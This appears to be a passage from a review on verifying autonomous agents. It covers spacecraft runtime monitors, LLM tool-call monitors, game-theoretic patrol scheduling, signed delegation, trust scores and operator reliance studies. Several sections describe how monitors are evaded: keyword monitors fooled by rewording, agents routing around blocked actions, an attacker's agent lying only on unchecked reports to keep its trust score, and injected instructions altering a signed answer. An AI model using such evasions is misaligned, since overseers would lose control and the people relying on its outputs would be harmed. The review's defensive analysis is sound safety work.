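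When a monitor fails to trip in time, the cause is often a wrong assumption about the vehicle. If a thruster fault halved the docking craft's braking power, it would need 4.6 metres to stop from 0.2 metres per second, including the distance covered during the reaction time. A monitor that acted at 4.3 metres, the most cautious value in the table, would act too late. Engineers can reduce this risk by having the craft measure its braking power with a short test burn before the final approach.

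The fallback can also be dangerous. If the docking craft went into safe mode 4 metres from the port and turned its panels to the sun without braking, it would hit the port 20 seconds later. Stopping works only temporarily, because a craft beside another in orbit usually drifts unless it keeps firing its thrusters. The fallback in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) therefore guides the craft onto an ellipse around the target that it can follow without using fuel. Safe mode would then be a last resort.

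Some good controllers are too complex to verify in advance, even as fallbacks. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace the advance proof. Before accepting the agent's next command, the monitor predicts the path the vehicle would take if it obeyed the command once and the fallback then took over. If the whole path is safe, the monitor accepts the command and stores the fallback's part of the path. If not, the vehicle follows the safe path stored earlier. They proved the method safe and used it to prevent collisions in simulations of groups of F-16 aircraft, although the neural networks flying the aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands. The guarantee requires a safe starting state and accurate predictions, so the failed thruster would defeat this method too.

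### A neural network in orbit with its monitors in shadow mode

The neural-network flight that AFRL announced in July 2026 took place within a single orbit and, unlike InnoCube's, tested a watchdog and guardrails. The watchdog was meant to detect when the network approached situations that nobody had verified, so that a backup could take over. The guardrails monitored the satellite's state and the network's output, and were meant to intervene near preset safety limits. Both ran in shadow mode, so neither affected the flight.

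Hobbs and colleagues describe what appears to be the same flight. The network chose the directions in which the satellite should point, and the satellite's existing control system turned it. The sensor had to stay within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the sun. Before launch, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight that included a copy of the satellite's attitude-control board. In the processor tests, the team found that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between them, and that the software had an error in how it calculated the directions.

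In orbit, the network turned the sensor away as the sun approached the target. The satellite met the sun limit throughout but stopped meeting the target limit after about 1,250 seconds. The watchdog, a statistical model fitted to simulated flights, estimated the probability of meeting both limits from the network's internal activity. Its estimate began to fall at about 900 seconds, which would have given almost six minutes' warning.

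Six minutes would be long enough for many backups to take over, but a backup might not have done any better. When the sun is less than 15 degrees from the target, no orientation can be within 30 degrees of the target and at least 45 degrees from the sun. A watchdog can correctly predict that the agent will miss a requirement even when no backup could meet it. The software should therefore check whether the backup is likely to perform better before switching.

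One correct forecast also doesn't show how often the watchdog would raise false alarms. A separate score of how unusual the situation was stayed low because the flight resembled the simulations. The flight therefore barely tested the watchdog's main purpose, recognising unfamiliar situations. Hobbs and colleagues left the guardrails' results for a later paper, and no backup took control in orbit. A reasonable next flight would deliberately have the network request a mildly unsafe direction, with the guardrails active and engineers watching, to test whether the handover works on a satellite that is already turning.

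### Rules for agents built on language models

An agent that schedules flights or sends records has no braking distance, but a monitor can still intercept its tool calls. The monitor has to keep track of earlier calls because the calls may be harmful only in sequence, as with the agent that read private files on GitHub and then published them. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) studied this in simulated military staff work in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*.

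In one of their examples, an agent organises the evacuation of casualties by air. It requests the protective marking that identifies a medical aircraft, plans a route across the front line, changes the list of cargo and sends the aircraft over the line. Each call is permissible by itself, but a free-text note in the cargo list mentions ammunition, and a medical aircraft may not carry ammunition under that marking. The rule is roughly

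(crossing the front line ∧ marked as medical) → ¬carrying ammunition.

Applying the rule requires knowing where the aircraft is, whether it received the marking earlier and still has it, and what the note means. Kekatos and colleagues therefore use three monitors. One tracks places, including which computers a casualty's record could reach. Another tracks history, such as whether someone authorised a release within a set period. The third checks the meaning of text. Each returns one of four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. The software uses the worst of the three verdicts, and it tries every call on a copy of the simulated world before letting the call take effect.

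The researchers wrote nine forbidden sequences of calls and nine legitimate ones.

| Monitors in use | Forbidden sequences that succeeded | Legitimate sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Any one of the three | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| The best pair, place and text | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All three, blocking only definite violations | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All three, blocking presumed violations too | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
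| A check of each call with no memory | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Nine cases are too few to rule out a true miss rate of up to 30 percent, so the researchers also generated 400 sequences with random variations in distances, timing and authority. The three monitors together missed no violation and refused no legitimate sequence, which puts the rates of missed violations and wrongful refusals below about 2 percent for cases of these kinds. The random cases also exposed a programming mistake that the handwritten cases had not revealed, which had made the software refuse all 33 legitimate requests to open one type of data channel. Each check took about five millionths of a second, so speed is no obstacle.

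To measure how refusals affect mission success, Kekatos and colleagues ran a simple scripted planner that did not know the rules through 400 missions. Without monitoring, it delivered the casualty's record in every mission but broke a rule in 77 percent of them. With monitoring, it never broke a rule and delivered the record in 85 percent. It gave up on the other 60 missions because no permitted facility was within reach. The 77 percent reflects how the researchers set up the missions and is not an estimate of how often real agents break rules.

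*Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a less encouraging experiment on agents that handle customers' transactions. Blocking 94 percent of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. The survey rates the certainty of most such findings as very low, since each rests on one or two narrow studies.

The two results differ partly because the scripted planner used the reason for each refusal to choose its next step. If the place was wrong, it tried the next facility, and if an authorisation was missing, it requested one. A language model may not respond as well. When Llama 3.2, a small model, replaced the script, the monitors refused an average of 4.6 calls per run, even though nobody had told the model to do anything forbidden. With only 12 runs, and current models far stronger, this result mainly shows that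 developers should measure completed work as well as blocked violations.

The text monitor was also only a list of keywords, so a note that described ammunition in other words would get past it. The method assumes that calls to every tool capable of a restricted effect pass through the monitors. Developers have to check this for each tool, because even a correct rule has no effect on a call that bypasses the monitors.

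### What a monitor cannot judge

An evacuation flight could satisfy every rule and still take the casualty to a hospital without a surgeon. Kekatos and colleagues note that their framework cannot express the requirement that a casualty must reach a surgical facility. Their rules concern the past and the present, so monitors can check them immediately, but nobody can tell halfway through a flight whether the aircraft will arrive. Engineers can add a deadline, such as arrival within an hour, but the monitor would report a failure only after the hour had passed. Checking whether the agent chose the best hospital falls to validation and to the people who review its plans.

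A monitor can also receive the same false information as the agent. In April 2005 a NASA spacecraft called DART was to approach a satellite and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* explains that its satellite-navigation receiver gave a speed wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, and that the preflight simulator had assumed a perfect reading. DART then missed the point in space that would have triggered accurate distance measurements from another sensor. Its collision-avoidance software relied on the same navigation data as its guidance. When DART struck the satellite at 1.5 metres per second, its computer calculated that it was 130 metres away and moving off at 0.3 metres per second.

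With those numbers, the docking rule would have calculated a huge margin and left the agent in control. A monitor for such a craft needs its own distance sensor, preferably of a different type, and should act on whichever reading indicates more danger. Two sensors with unrelated faults would rarely miss the same dangerous approach, but false trips would nearly double because either sensor could cause one. In *Safe-ROS*, the safety agent and navigation software still share one laser scanner and one computer, so both would miss an obstacle that the scanner failed to detect.

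## Assessing agents that face a deliberate adversary

A faulty receiver accidentally misled both DART's guidance and its collision-avoidance software. An attacker would try to do the same deliberately at the worst possible moment, which makes a good test record less reassuring. Suppose a scheduling agent leaves an airport terminal unguarded for the same hour every week. A randomly timed incident would fall in that hour 0.6 percent of the time, but an attacker who had watched the terminal for a month could strike then every time. The agent's average coverage is 99.4 percent in both cases. Assessors therefore need to know how the agent performs against an opponent who looks for its weakest point.

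### Choosing patrols that an attacker can watch

Milind Tambe's research group worked with US security agencies to build three agents that face deliberate adversaries. ARMOR began scheduling vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport in August 2007. IRIS began assigning US air marshals to flights in 2009, and PROTECT began scheduling Coast Guard boat patrols in Boston in April 2011.

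All three solve a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game. The defender moves first by committing to a probability of guarding each target. The attacker watches long enough to learn these probabilities, then picks the most attractive target without knowing what the defender will do that day. The agent looks for the probabilities that give the defender the best outcome once the attacker has chosen, and uses them to draw each schedule at random.

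*PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with two targets, in which numbers show how good or bad each outcome is for each side.

| Target attacked | Defender, if guarded | Defender, if unguarded | Attacker, if guarded | Attacker, if unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −3 | −4 | 4 |
| B | 10 | −7 | −1 | 2 |

Suppose the defender has one patrol, which guards A with probability x and B otherwise. The attacker can expect

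A: −4x + 4(1 − x) = 4 − 8x

B: −1(1 − x) + 2x = 3x − 1.

The attacker's expected payoffs from A and B are equal when x = 5/11, or about 45.5 percent. The attacker prefers A when x is lower and B when it is higher. The defender's expected payoff is 8x − 3 from an attack on A and 10 − 17x from an attack on B.

| Chance of guarding A | Attacker's choice | Defender's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | A | −3.00 |
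| 45% | A | 0.60 |
| 46% | B | 2.18 |
| 50% | B | 1.50 |
| 100% | B | −7.00 |

The best schedule guards A just often enough that the attacker prefers B, where the patrol is more likely to be. Choosing the site by coin toss achieves most of the gain over a fixed patrol, so a fair evaluation has to compare the agent with simple random scheduling as well as with the fixed patrol. The best schedule also leaves little margin for error, because if other duties cut the time crews guarded A from 46 percent to 45, the expected result would fall from 2.18 to 0.60.

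PROTECT's designers dealt with this by dropping the assumption that attackers always choose perfectly. They used a model called quantal response, in which the attacker picks target i with probability

q_i = e^(λG_i) ÷ (sum of e^(λG_j) over all targets j),

where G_i is the attacker's expected payoff from target i. With λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches perfect calculation. Coast Guard experts ruled out both extremes, and the team settled on λ = 1.5. In the example, an attacker of this kind facing 46 percent coverage of A would still attack A 48 percent of the time, and the defender's expected result would be 1.46 instead of 2.18. The value of λ came from discussions with experts and a calculation over the range they thought plausible, and Shieh and colleagues acknowledge that choosing it remains a complex issue.

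Real problems are much larger. Lord (2009) reports in *Federal Air Marshal Service* that the marshals help protect about 29,000 flights a day. Tambe (2022) writes in *Game Theory and Security* that even 20 marshals and 1,000 flights allow some 10^41 combinations. His group's algorithm needs only about 1,000 of these, because it starts with a few and adds only those that would improve the defender's result.

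### Evidence without attacks

A direct test would compare the number of successful attacks with and without the agent. Suppose an airport had faced one serious attempt every 20 years. By the 3/T rule used earlier for failure-free tests, it would need 60 years without one to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate had fallen at all. Even then, evaluators could not tell whether the agent had deterred attackers, sent them elsewhere or had nothing to do with the fall. Switching such a system on and off to compare days would be impractical at best and unethical at worst, according to *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010). Evaluators have therefore had to combine several weaker kinds of evidence.

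The easiest evidence to get comes from the game model itself. In ARMOR's model, three dog teams on its schedule gave a better expected result than six teams placed uniformly at random. But ARMOR chooses its schedule to maximise that score, so a better result was almost guaranteed. The comparison shows how much the schedule gains if the payoffs and the model of the attacker are right. Tambe's figure of a 350 percent increase in expected utility from PROTECT has the same limitation.

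Evaluators learn more by changing the assumptions behind a defender's strategy. When Taylor and colleagues made the defender's losses from a successful attack four times as large, ARMOR's strategy stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two, but they warn that other changes in the payoffs could alter a schedule arbitrarily. PROTECT's team simulated attackers who misjudged the patrol frequencies, crews who departed from their schedules, and errors in the attacker's payoffs. PROTECT did better than a schedule designed for a perfectly rational attacker, and its lead grew as the attackers' observations and the crews' execution became less accurate.

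Experiments with people test the model of the attacker. Taylor and colleagues describe a game in which volunteers, playing for money, learned how pirates guarded their gold and then chose where to strike. ARMOR's schedules beat uniform random ones in every condition, whether the volunteers saw all of the defence or none of it. This is useful evidence about how people choose in general, though a terrorist may choose differently.

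Evaluators can also measure how predictable a schedule is without waiting for an attack. Before ARMOR, the airport police kept a checkpoint at one site all day and rotated through the sites in the same repeating order. With ARMOR, they moved checkpoints during the day. In Boston, the number of patrols used to dip on one day of the week and peak on another, and visits to valuable targets varied from day to day. Under PROTECT, the dip disappeared and the more valuable areas consistently got more visits.

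But other changes happened at the same time. A larger budget let the airport run several checkpoints at once. In Boston, the Coast Guard set up a team of mock attackers to assess the port as people linked to al-Qaida might see it. The team rated deterrence higher after PROTECT than before, but it had also given the boat crews better guidance on how to patrol. Crews reported more illicit activity afterwards, which Shieh and colleagues credit to the guidance and the software together. Introducing the two a few months apart could have separated their effects.

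Seizures are the best available evidence of how ARMOR performs against real opponents. In January 2009, seven stops at its checkpoints turned up firearms and led to four or five arrests (the paper's text and its list disagree). Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging but not conclusive. Nobody knows how many weapons got through, or what the old schedule would have caught with the same number of checkpoints.

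Expert opinion was favourable but not independent. *Viterbi-CREATE Anti-Terror Program to Protect Airports Passes 6-month Review* (Gribben, 2008) reports that airport police, the Transportation Security Administration and ARMOR's developers together reviewed its six-month trial. Tambe reports that IRIS outperformed an expert human scheduler over six months, though he does not explain the scoring in the lecture. His earlier lecture, *Case Studies from past 15 years of work* (Tambe, 2021), lists among the lessons of these projects that domain experts may not provide a scientific evaluation.

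Experts can also mistake correct behaviour for a fault. A Coast Guard user noticed that PROTECT had scheduled no patrols starting at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days and suspected a bug. If each of 60 patrols starts at a random hour, the chance that none starts in a given hour is (23/24)^60, or 8 percent. On average, about two of the 24 hours will therefore have no patrols starting in them, as the user found.

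Where offences are common, evaluators can test the method more directly. Tambe's group compared game-theoretic patrols on trains with conventional ones over 21 days under identical conditions, counting captures, warnings and violations per half hour. To combat poaching, the group used a related program, PAWS, to predict where poachers would set snares. In a Cambodian wildlife sanctuary, rangers found 521 snares a month with PAWS in 2019, up from 101 a month in 2018. More poaching or longer patrols could explain part of that increase. A six-month trial in three protected areas provides better evidence because it compared snares found per square kilometre patrolled in places the program had rated high or low risk. Such trials support the general approach, but their results may not apply to terrorists, who may plan for a year and attack once, whereas poachers and petty offenders get many attempts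 and learn from them.

### What became of the three systems

In June 2016 Tambe told Route Fifty (*Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security*) that all the applications were still in use. PROTECT was running in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Houston, and ARMOR had moved to Armorway, a company run by Tambe's former students. In *Stackelberg Security Games* (2018), Sinha, Fang and colleagues called such systems one of the most successful real-world applications of game theory, though several of these researchers had helped build them. PROTECT had apparently ended by then, since Tambe dated it from 2011 to 2017 in a 2022 lecture, without saying why it ended.

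It is less clear what happened to IRIS. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2016) found that the air marshal service deployed its staff only partly according to assessed risk, and recommended a documented risk assessment. By November 2020 the service was prioritizing flights with passengers who matched intelligence-based screening rules and was revising its strategy again, so GAO closed one of its recommendations as not implemented. If IRIS was still in use, its payoffs would also have had to change, because a flight's risk now depended on who had booked a seat.

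Tambe's lectures also list not setting an end date as a mistake. With one, someone would have had to check whether the payoffs still described the port or airport. PROTECT's payoffs came from risk analysts who had studied Boston's targets, and a schedule optimal for those payoffs could leave a new fuel terminal with few patrols.

### Whose messages an agent should accept

An attacker can also reach an agent through the other agents it works with. Suppose a county's flood agent asks a road agency's agent which bridges are open, and that agent passes part of the job to a contractor's agent. When the county's agent receives the message "Bridge 7 is open", it needs to check that the message came from the contractor, that nobody altered it on the way, and that the road agency had given the contractor the job before using it to route ambulances.

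Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, built a system of signed records for such checks. Each organisation signs with a private key, and anyone can check a signature using the matching public key in a registry. When the contractor's agent produces an answer, its host software, not the language model, computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the answer that changes if any character changes. The software then signs a record containing the hash, an expiry time, a number used only once and a reference to the request that led to the answer. The receiver checks the signature, recomputes the hash from the message it received, and rejects expired or repeated records.

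This leaves open whether the road agency delegated the job. In a simple chain of records, only the contractor signs the claim "the road agency asked me to do this", so a thief with the contractor's key could attach false reports to any agency's request. Liu and Yu therefore require both organisations to sign each handover between them, so the thief would also need the road agency's key.

Liu and Yu tested the system with 27,000 altered records, such as chains with a missing link or a part copied from another chain, and it accepted none. With 1,000 attempts for each combination of attack and design, that would put the acceptance rate below about 0.4 percent, but a real attacker could try something the researchers didn't test. They treat the result only as a check that their program works as designed. The stronger evidence is a short proof that anyone who forged a delegation without the parent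 organisation's key would have to break the underlying cryptography.

In 30 runs of a live workflow with a language model, the double signatures raised the average time from 771 to 813 milliseconds. Both organisations must also be online when one delegates to the other, and a request without the second signature fails. In a flood, a road agency that lost its connection could not hand over new work, so responders would need a fallback such as a phone call. The design does not protect against a thief who has both keys, an attacker who takes over the hosting software, or a registry that admits impostors.

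A valid signature also shows only who sent the claim about the bridge, not whether it is true. If an attacker hid instructions in a document the contractor's agent read, and those instructions changed its answer, the hosting software would still sign the wrong answer. Investigators could trace that answer afterwards, but the ambulances might already be on their way.

### Permissions that shrink when trust falls

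Reputation scores address this problem by tracking whether an agent's past answers proved sound. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, keep two running totals for each agent, a for passed checks and b for failed ones. Before each update, both totals shrink slightly so that old behaviour counts for less. A pass adds 1 to a, a failure adds 3 to b, and the score is a/(a + b). An agent that passes a share ρ of its checks settles at

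ρ ÷ (ρ + 3(1 − ρ)).

An agent that passes 90 percent therefore settles at 0.75, and one that passes 30 percent at about 0.13.

A single score is easy to manipulate. An attacker's agent could be polite and cooperative for weeks, earn broad permissions and then start giving false information while remaining just as agreeable. Nipu and colleagues keep five scores, covering the accuracy of an agent's information, its behaviour, whether it keeps to its role, its social accountability and its compliance with institutional rules. They combine these with a formula that stays close to the lowest score. If four scores stood at 0.75 and accuracy fell to 0.13, the formula would give about 0.16, whereas an average would give 0.63, enough for a permission that required 0.55. They also lower the other scores when accuracy falls, since the rest of an agent's conduct means little if its facts are wrong. The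 software recalculates permissions at every step and withdraws any that the agent no longer qualifies for.

In 400 simulated runs, an agent's accuracy collapsed while its behaviour stayed agreeable. The system withdrew the agent's high-risk permission after 3.1 steps on average, whereas a rule based only on behaviour would never have withdrawn it. Under the published update rule, however, the accuracy score would fall only from 0.75 to about 0.68 in three steps, so the combined score must already have been close to the threshold. With so little margin, an honest agent could lose its permissions after a short run of bad luck. The paper does not report how often that would happen.

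The simulation also assumed that accuracy could be checked at every step, which for the bridge report would mean somebody looking at the bridge. An attacker who knew which reports were checked could tell the truth in those, lie in the others, and keep a high score. Three steps is also too slow if one of them involves an irreversible action. Organisations would still need a person to approve such actions, however good the agent's reputation, and would need to choose some checks at random, as ARMOR does with its checkpoints.

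### Forged commands and false readings

A spacecraft has to decide which radio messages to obey. In a common form of command authentication, the ground station and the craft share a secret key. The station uses the key to compute a code from each command and sends both. The craft repeats the calculation and rejects the command if the codes differ. The code must also cover a counter that rises with each command, or an attacker could record a genuine order to fire a thruster and send it again later. Engineers should test what happens when the counters on the ground and in orbit no longer match, because operators cannot control a craft that rejects their commands, and an attacker could target any procedure for resetting the counter.

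These rules suit formal verification. Engineers can state that the craft never executes a command without a valid code,

□(command_executed → code_valid),

and have a model checker search every sequence of messages from an attacker who can copy, delay, delete or invent messages but does not have the key. Unlike random tests, the search includes the attacker's best move within the model. Cardoso, Kourtis and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Verification and Validation for Space Autonomous Systems*, note that verification has often concentrated on safety, and that researchers have begun to bring security properties into it. One team, for example, used a proof assistant to formalise a security-relevant part of PikeOS, an operating system used in aircraft and spacecraft.

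Authentication does not stop a bad command from a legitimate sender, so a robot also needs limits that apply to every sender. The same review describes a runtime monitor that checked, in a simulation of the Curiosity rover, that wheel speed commands never exceeded a safe limit. It added almost no delay at up to 5,000 messages a second. A forged command could still send the rover the wrong way within that speed limit.

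False sensor readings are harder to stop than forged commands, because they can mislead an agent whose commands are all authentic. A second sensor guards well against unrelated faults, but it adds protection against an attacker only if deceiving it takes a different kind of attack, since an attacker who can deceive both sensors will do so at the same moment. A docking craft could compare satellite navigation, which depends on radio signals, with a camera that measures how large the port appears.

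Engineers can also check readings against physics, since a craft that has not fired its thrusters should not suddenly change speed. Any such check must tolerate ordinary noise. If it ignores errors below 0.02 metres per second, an attacker who stays just under that limit for ten minutes can shift the craft's estimated position by almost 12 metres, nearly three times the 4.3 metres at which the docking monitor had to act. Testers should therefore report the largest error the check can miss, as well as the share of random faults it detects.

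Nipu and colleagues suggest including measures of sensor anomalies in an agent's trust score, so that a robot with suspicious readings would lose permission for risky movements, but they have not tested this. A trial would have to include false readings designed to make a healthy robot lose its permissions, because an attacker may only want to keep a rescue robot from entering.

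## Matching operators' trust to the agent's reliability

Many of the safeguards described so far rely on a person to approve an irreversible action, check a draft map or watch a satellite's telemetry. That person may accept wrong advice (over-reliance) or reject correct advice (under-reliance). Over-reliance also includes missing a problem because the agent didn't mention it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms are a common cause of under-reliance.

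To measure both errors, researchers give people an agent's answers, having checked beforehand which are right, and count

over-reliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers given

under-reliance = right answers rejected ÷ right answers given.

Someone who accepts everything scores 100 percent on the first measure and 0 on the second, so neither is enough alone. Questionnaires cannot replace these measures, because studies reviewed in *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that people's reported trust can differ from their actual reliance. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), the usual test of whether trust is appropriate is to vary the agent's reliability and see how much people rely on it.

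### A robot guide that had already failed

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot out of a building that seemed to be on fire. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the set-up. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled there twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in through.

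All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform badly. Since all 13 people in that half followed it, we can be 95 percent confident that at least 79 percent of similar people would do the same. But the robot pointed to a real exit, so following it was not clearly a mistake. Most of the volunteers were also students, who may have assumed that a university experiment was safe.

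The follow-up tests are better evidence of over-reliance. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people still did not leave the way they had come in. However, only 16 of Georgia Tech's 42 volunteers took part in any of the follow-up tests.

In the same group's earlier virtual experiments, people had not followed a faulty robot. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that a sense of real danger may increase trust, perhaps because people want to hand over responsibility. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that in later simulations, people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. Because behaviour changes so much with the setting, an emergency service should test reliance in realistic drills. The drills should also time how long people take to start moving, since *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for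 Human-Robot Interaction Research* raises the risk that evacuees may wait for a robot before they leave.

### Dispatchers who ignored correct alerts

Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen made the opposite error. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that listened to emergency calls and estimated every second how likely it was that the patient's heart had stopped. Above a set probability, it showed an alert on the dispatcher's main screen, which the dispatcher could ignore or act on by immediately sending an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor.

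In 169,049 calls, which included 1,110 cardiac arrests, the software recognised 85.0 percent of the arrests and the dispatchers recognised 77.5 percent. The software also raised more false alarms. Only 17.8 percent of its alerts were for actual arrests, compared with 55.8 percent of the arrests that dispatchers suspected.

In the trial, whenever the software suspected a cardiac arrest, a computer decided at random whether the dispatcher would see the alert. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed arrests (93.1 percent) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5 percent) without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the alert appeared after about 1.4 minutes.

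The alerts may still have helped, since the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points in recognition to a gain of about 7. The trial included only calls that the software had flagged, and dispatchers who saw no alert recognised 90.5 percent of those arrests, so the alerts could add 9.5 points at most. The researchers had planned the trial's size around a difference of 10.

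Dispatchers who saw the alerts still missed 22 arrests, which is under-reliance. But more than four in five alerts were false, so their caution is understandable. If dispatchers in both groups had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest. A service has to decide whether recognising those arrests justifies sending the extra ambulances before it can call the dispatchers' caution a mistake. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that the dispatchers should have had more training and that the software needs to raise fewer false alarms.

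A Swedish trial had more success. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied 1,245 situations in which several low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. Their software marked the patient it rated at highest risk. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the sickest patient, judged by vital signs measured later, 68.3 percent of the time with the software and 62.5 percent without it. Random choice would have picked the sickest patient 55.7 percent of the time. The improvement is borderline statistically significant, and changing the random seed used to fill in missing data could move it to either side of the threshold.

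The Swedish dispatchers chose the patient the software marked in 80.9 percent of cases. If they had always followed the software, they would have been right 72.2 percent of the time. In the fifth of cases where they overrode it, its choice would apparently have been right about 20 percentage points more often than theirs. They may have accepted more advice than the Danish dispatchers because they requested it by pressing a button and because following it required no extra ambulance.

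Low uptake does not always mean under-reliance. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports that an accurate risk score changed the treatment plans of only 1 in 644 emergency-department patients. Doctors may have ignored useful information, but a correct prediction does not always call for different treatment.

### Advisers that argue their case

An agent built on a language model can argue for its answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to defend, so that it was always right for some people and always wrong for others.

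When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable adviser 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without this feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded people 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the one that was always right. People tended to start with high trust and lower it only when they saw evidence of mistakes. They also followed language models more often than human advisers, 83 percent of the time compared with 65 percent.

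A mapping analyst may not find out for days whether a flood map was right, and may never find out for most maps. The experiment suggests that the analyst's trust could stay high however bad the agent was. But its first version tested 123 students on questions chosen to be difficult, and specialists have more knowledge to help them resist a bad argument.

Specialists can also be misled by automated advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The researchers began with correct suggestions to make the system credible,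 but because every radiologist saw them, the experiment can't show how much they contributed to the later errors.

Experiments may also exaggerate over-reliance. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that over-reliance was much weaker, or absent, in studies that gave experts tasks matching their own work. Many of the studies that did find over-reliance used paid online participants with little reason to check carefully.

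Professionals can also make too little use of a good adviser. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 percent, and those without it scored 74 percent. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. That model is now old, but a stronger one would not help more if physicians kept to their own first diagnosis.

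### Spacecraft operators

There is much less evidence about the people who supervise spacecraft. The mock-up interface in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* also includes a timeline that shows when and why the safety filter overrode the neural network, so that operators can learn where the network is weak. The team left a study with experienced spacecraft operators for later. *Toward Trusted Onboard AI* describes a proposed mission, DORRE, that would have agents in orbit and student teams respond to the same events, but the mission had not flown when the paper appeared in 2025.

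Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, had 12 volunteers supervise a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. The system was right 67 or 84 percent of the time, depending on the session. A statistical model predicted each volunteer's reported trust from sensor readings, such as heartbeat, brain activity and eye movements, and other data. In trials not used to train it, the model accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in reported trust, but the researchers did not test it on new people. Such a model could warn that an operator's trust was rising, but a control centre would still need the agent's error rate to know whether the rise was justified.

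### Measuring the reviewer

An agency that relies on human approval needs to know how many mistakes its reviewers catch. Suppose, as an illustration, that a mapping agent gets 10 percent of its maps wrong. Out of 1,000 maps, 100 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of them stops 60 and lets 40 through, so 4 percent of all the maps are uncaught errors. After weeks of mostly correct output, the same reviewer may look less carefully and catch only 20 percent. Then 80 wrong maps get through, or 8 percent. In general,

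uncaught errors = agent's error rate × (1 − share caught).

If the service replaced the agent with one that was wrong only 5 percent of the time, the less careful reviewer would let through errors in 5 × 0.8 = 4 percent of cases, the same rate the service started with.

A falling rejection rate does not always mean that the agent is improving. In the example, the reviewer's rejections fall from 6 percent of maps to 2 percent while the number of wrong maps that get through doubles. Under the staged protocol of Angelidis and colleagues, an agent whose maps enter the normal quality checks can advance once reviewers reject few of them, so a tired reviewer could help an unreliable agent gain more authority.

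A service can avoid this by planting maps with known mistakes in the reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. Twenty such maps are enough to tell the two kinds of reviewing apart. A reviewer who catches 60 percent on average would catch eight or fewer only about 6 percent of the time, while one who catches 20 percent on average would catch nine or more only about 1 percent of the time. The planted mistakes should resemble the agent's real ones, such as using an image taken before the flood, and the software must remove every planted map before release. The service should also plant correct maps that look odd, to measure how often reviewers reject good work.

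Reviewers also need to be able to reject a map as easily as they approve it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A service that requires one click to approve a map but a written report to reject it encourages over-reliance.

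### Ways of adjusting trust

Planted errors could also improve reliance, because the service can immediately tell reviewers which ones they missed. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people's reliance matched the adviser's accuracy only when they had such feedback. Applying this result to reviewers is an argument by analogy, so a service should test it by giving feedback to half its reviewers and comparing the two groups' catch rates a few months later.

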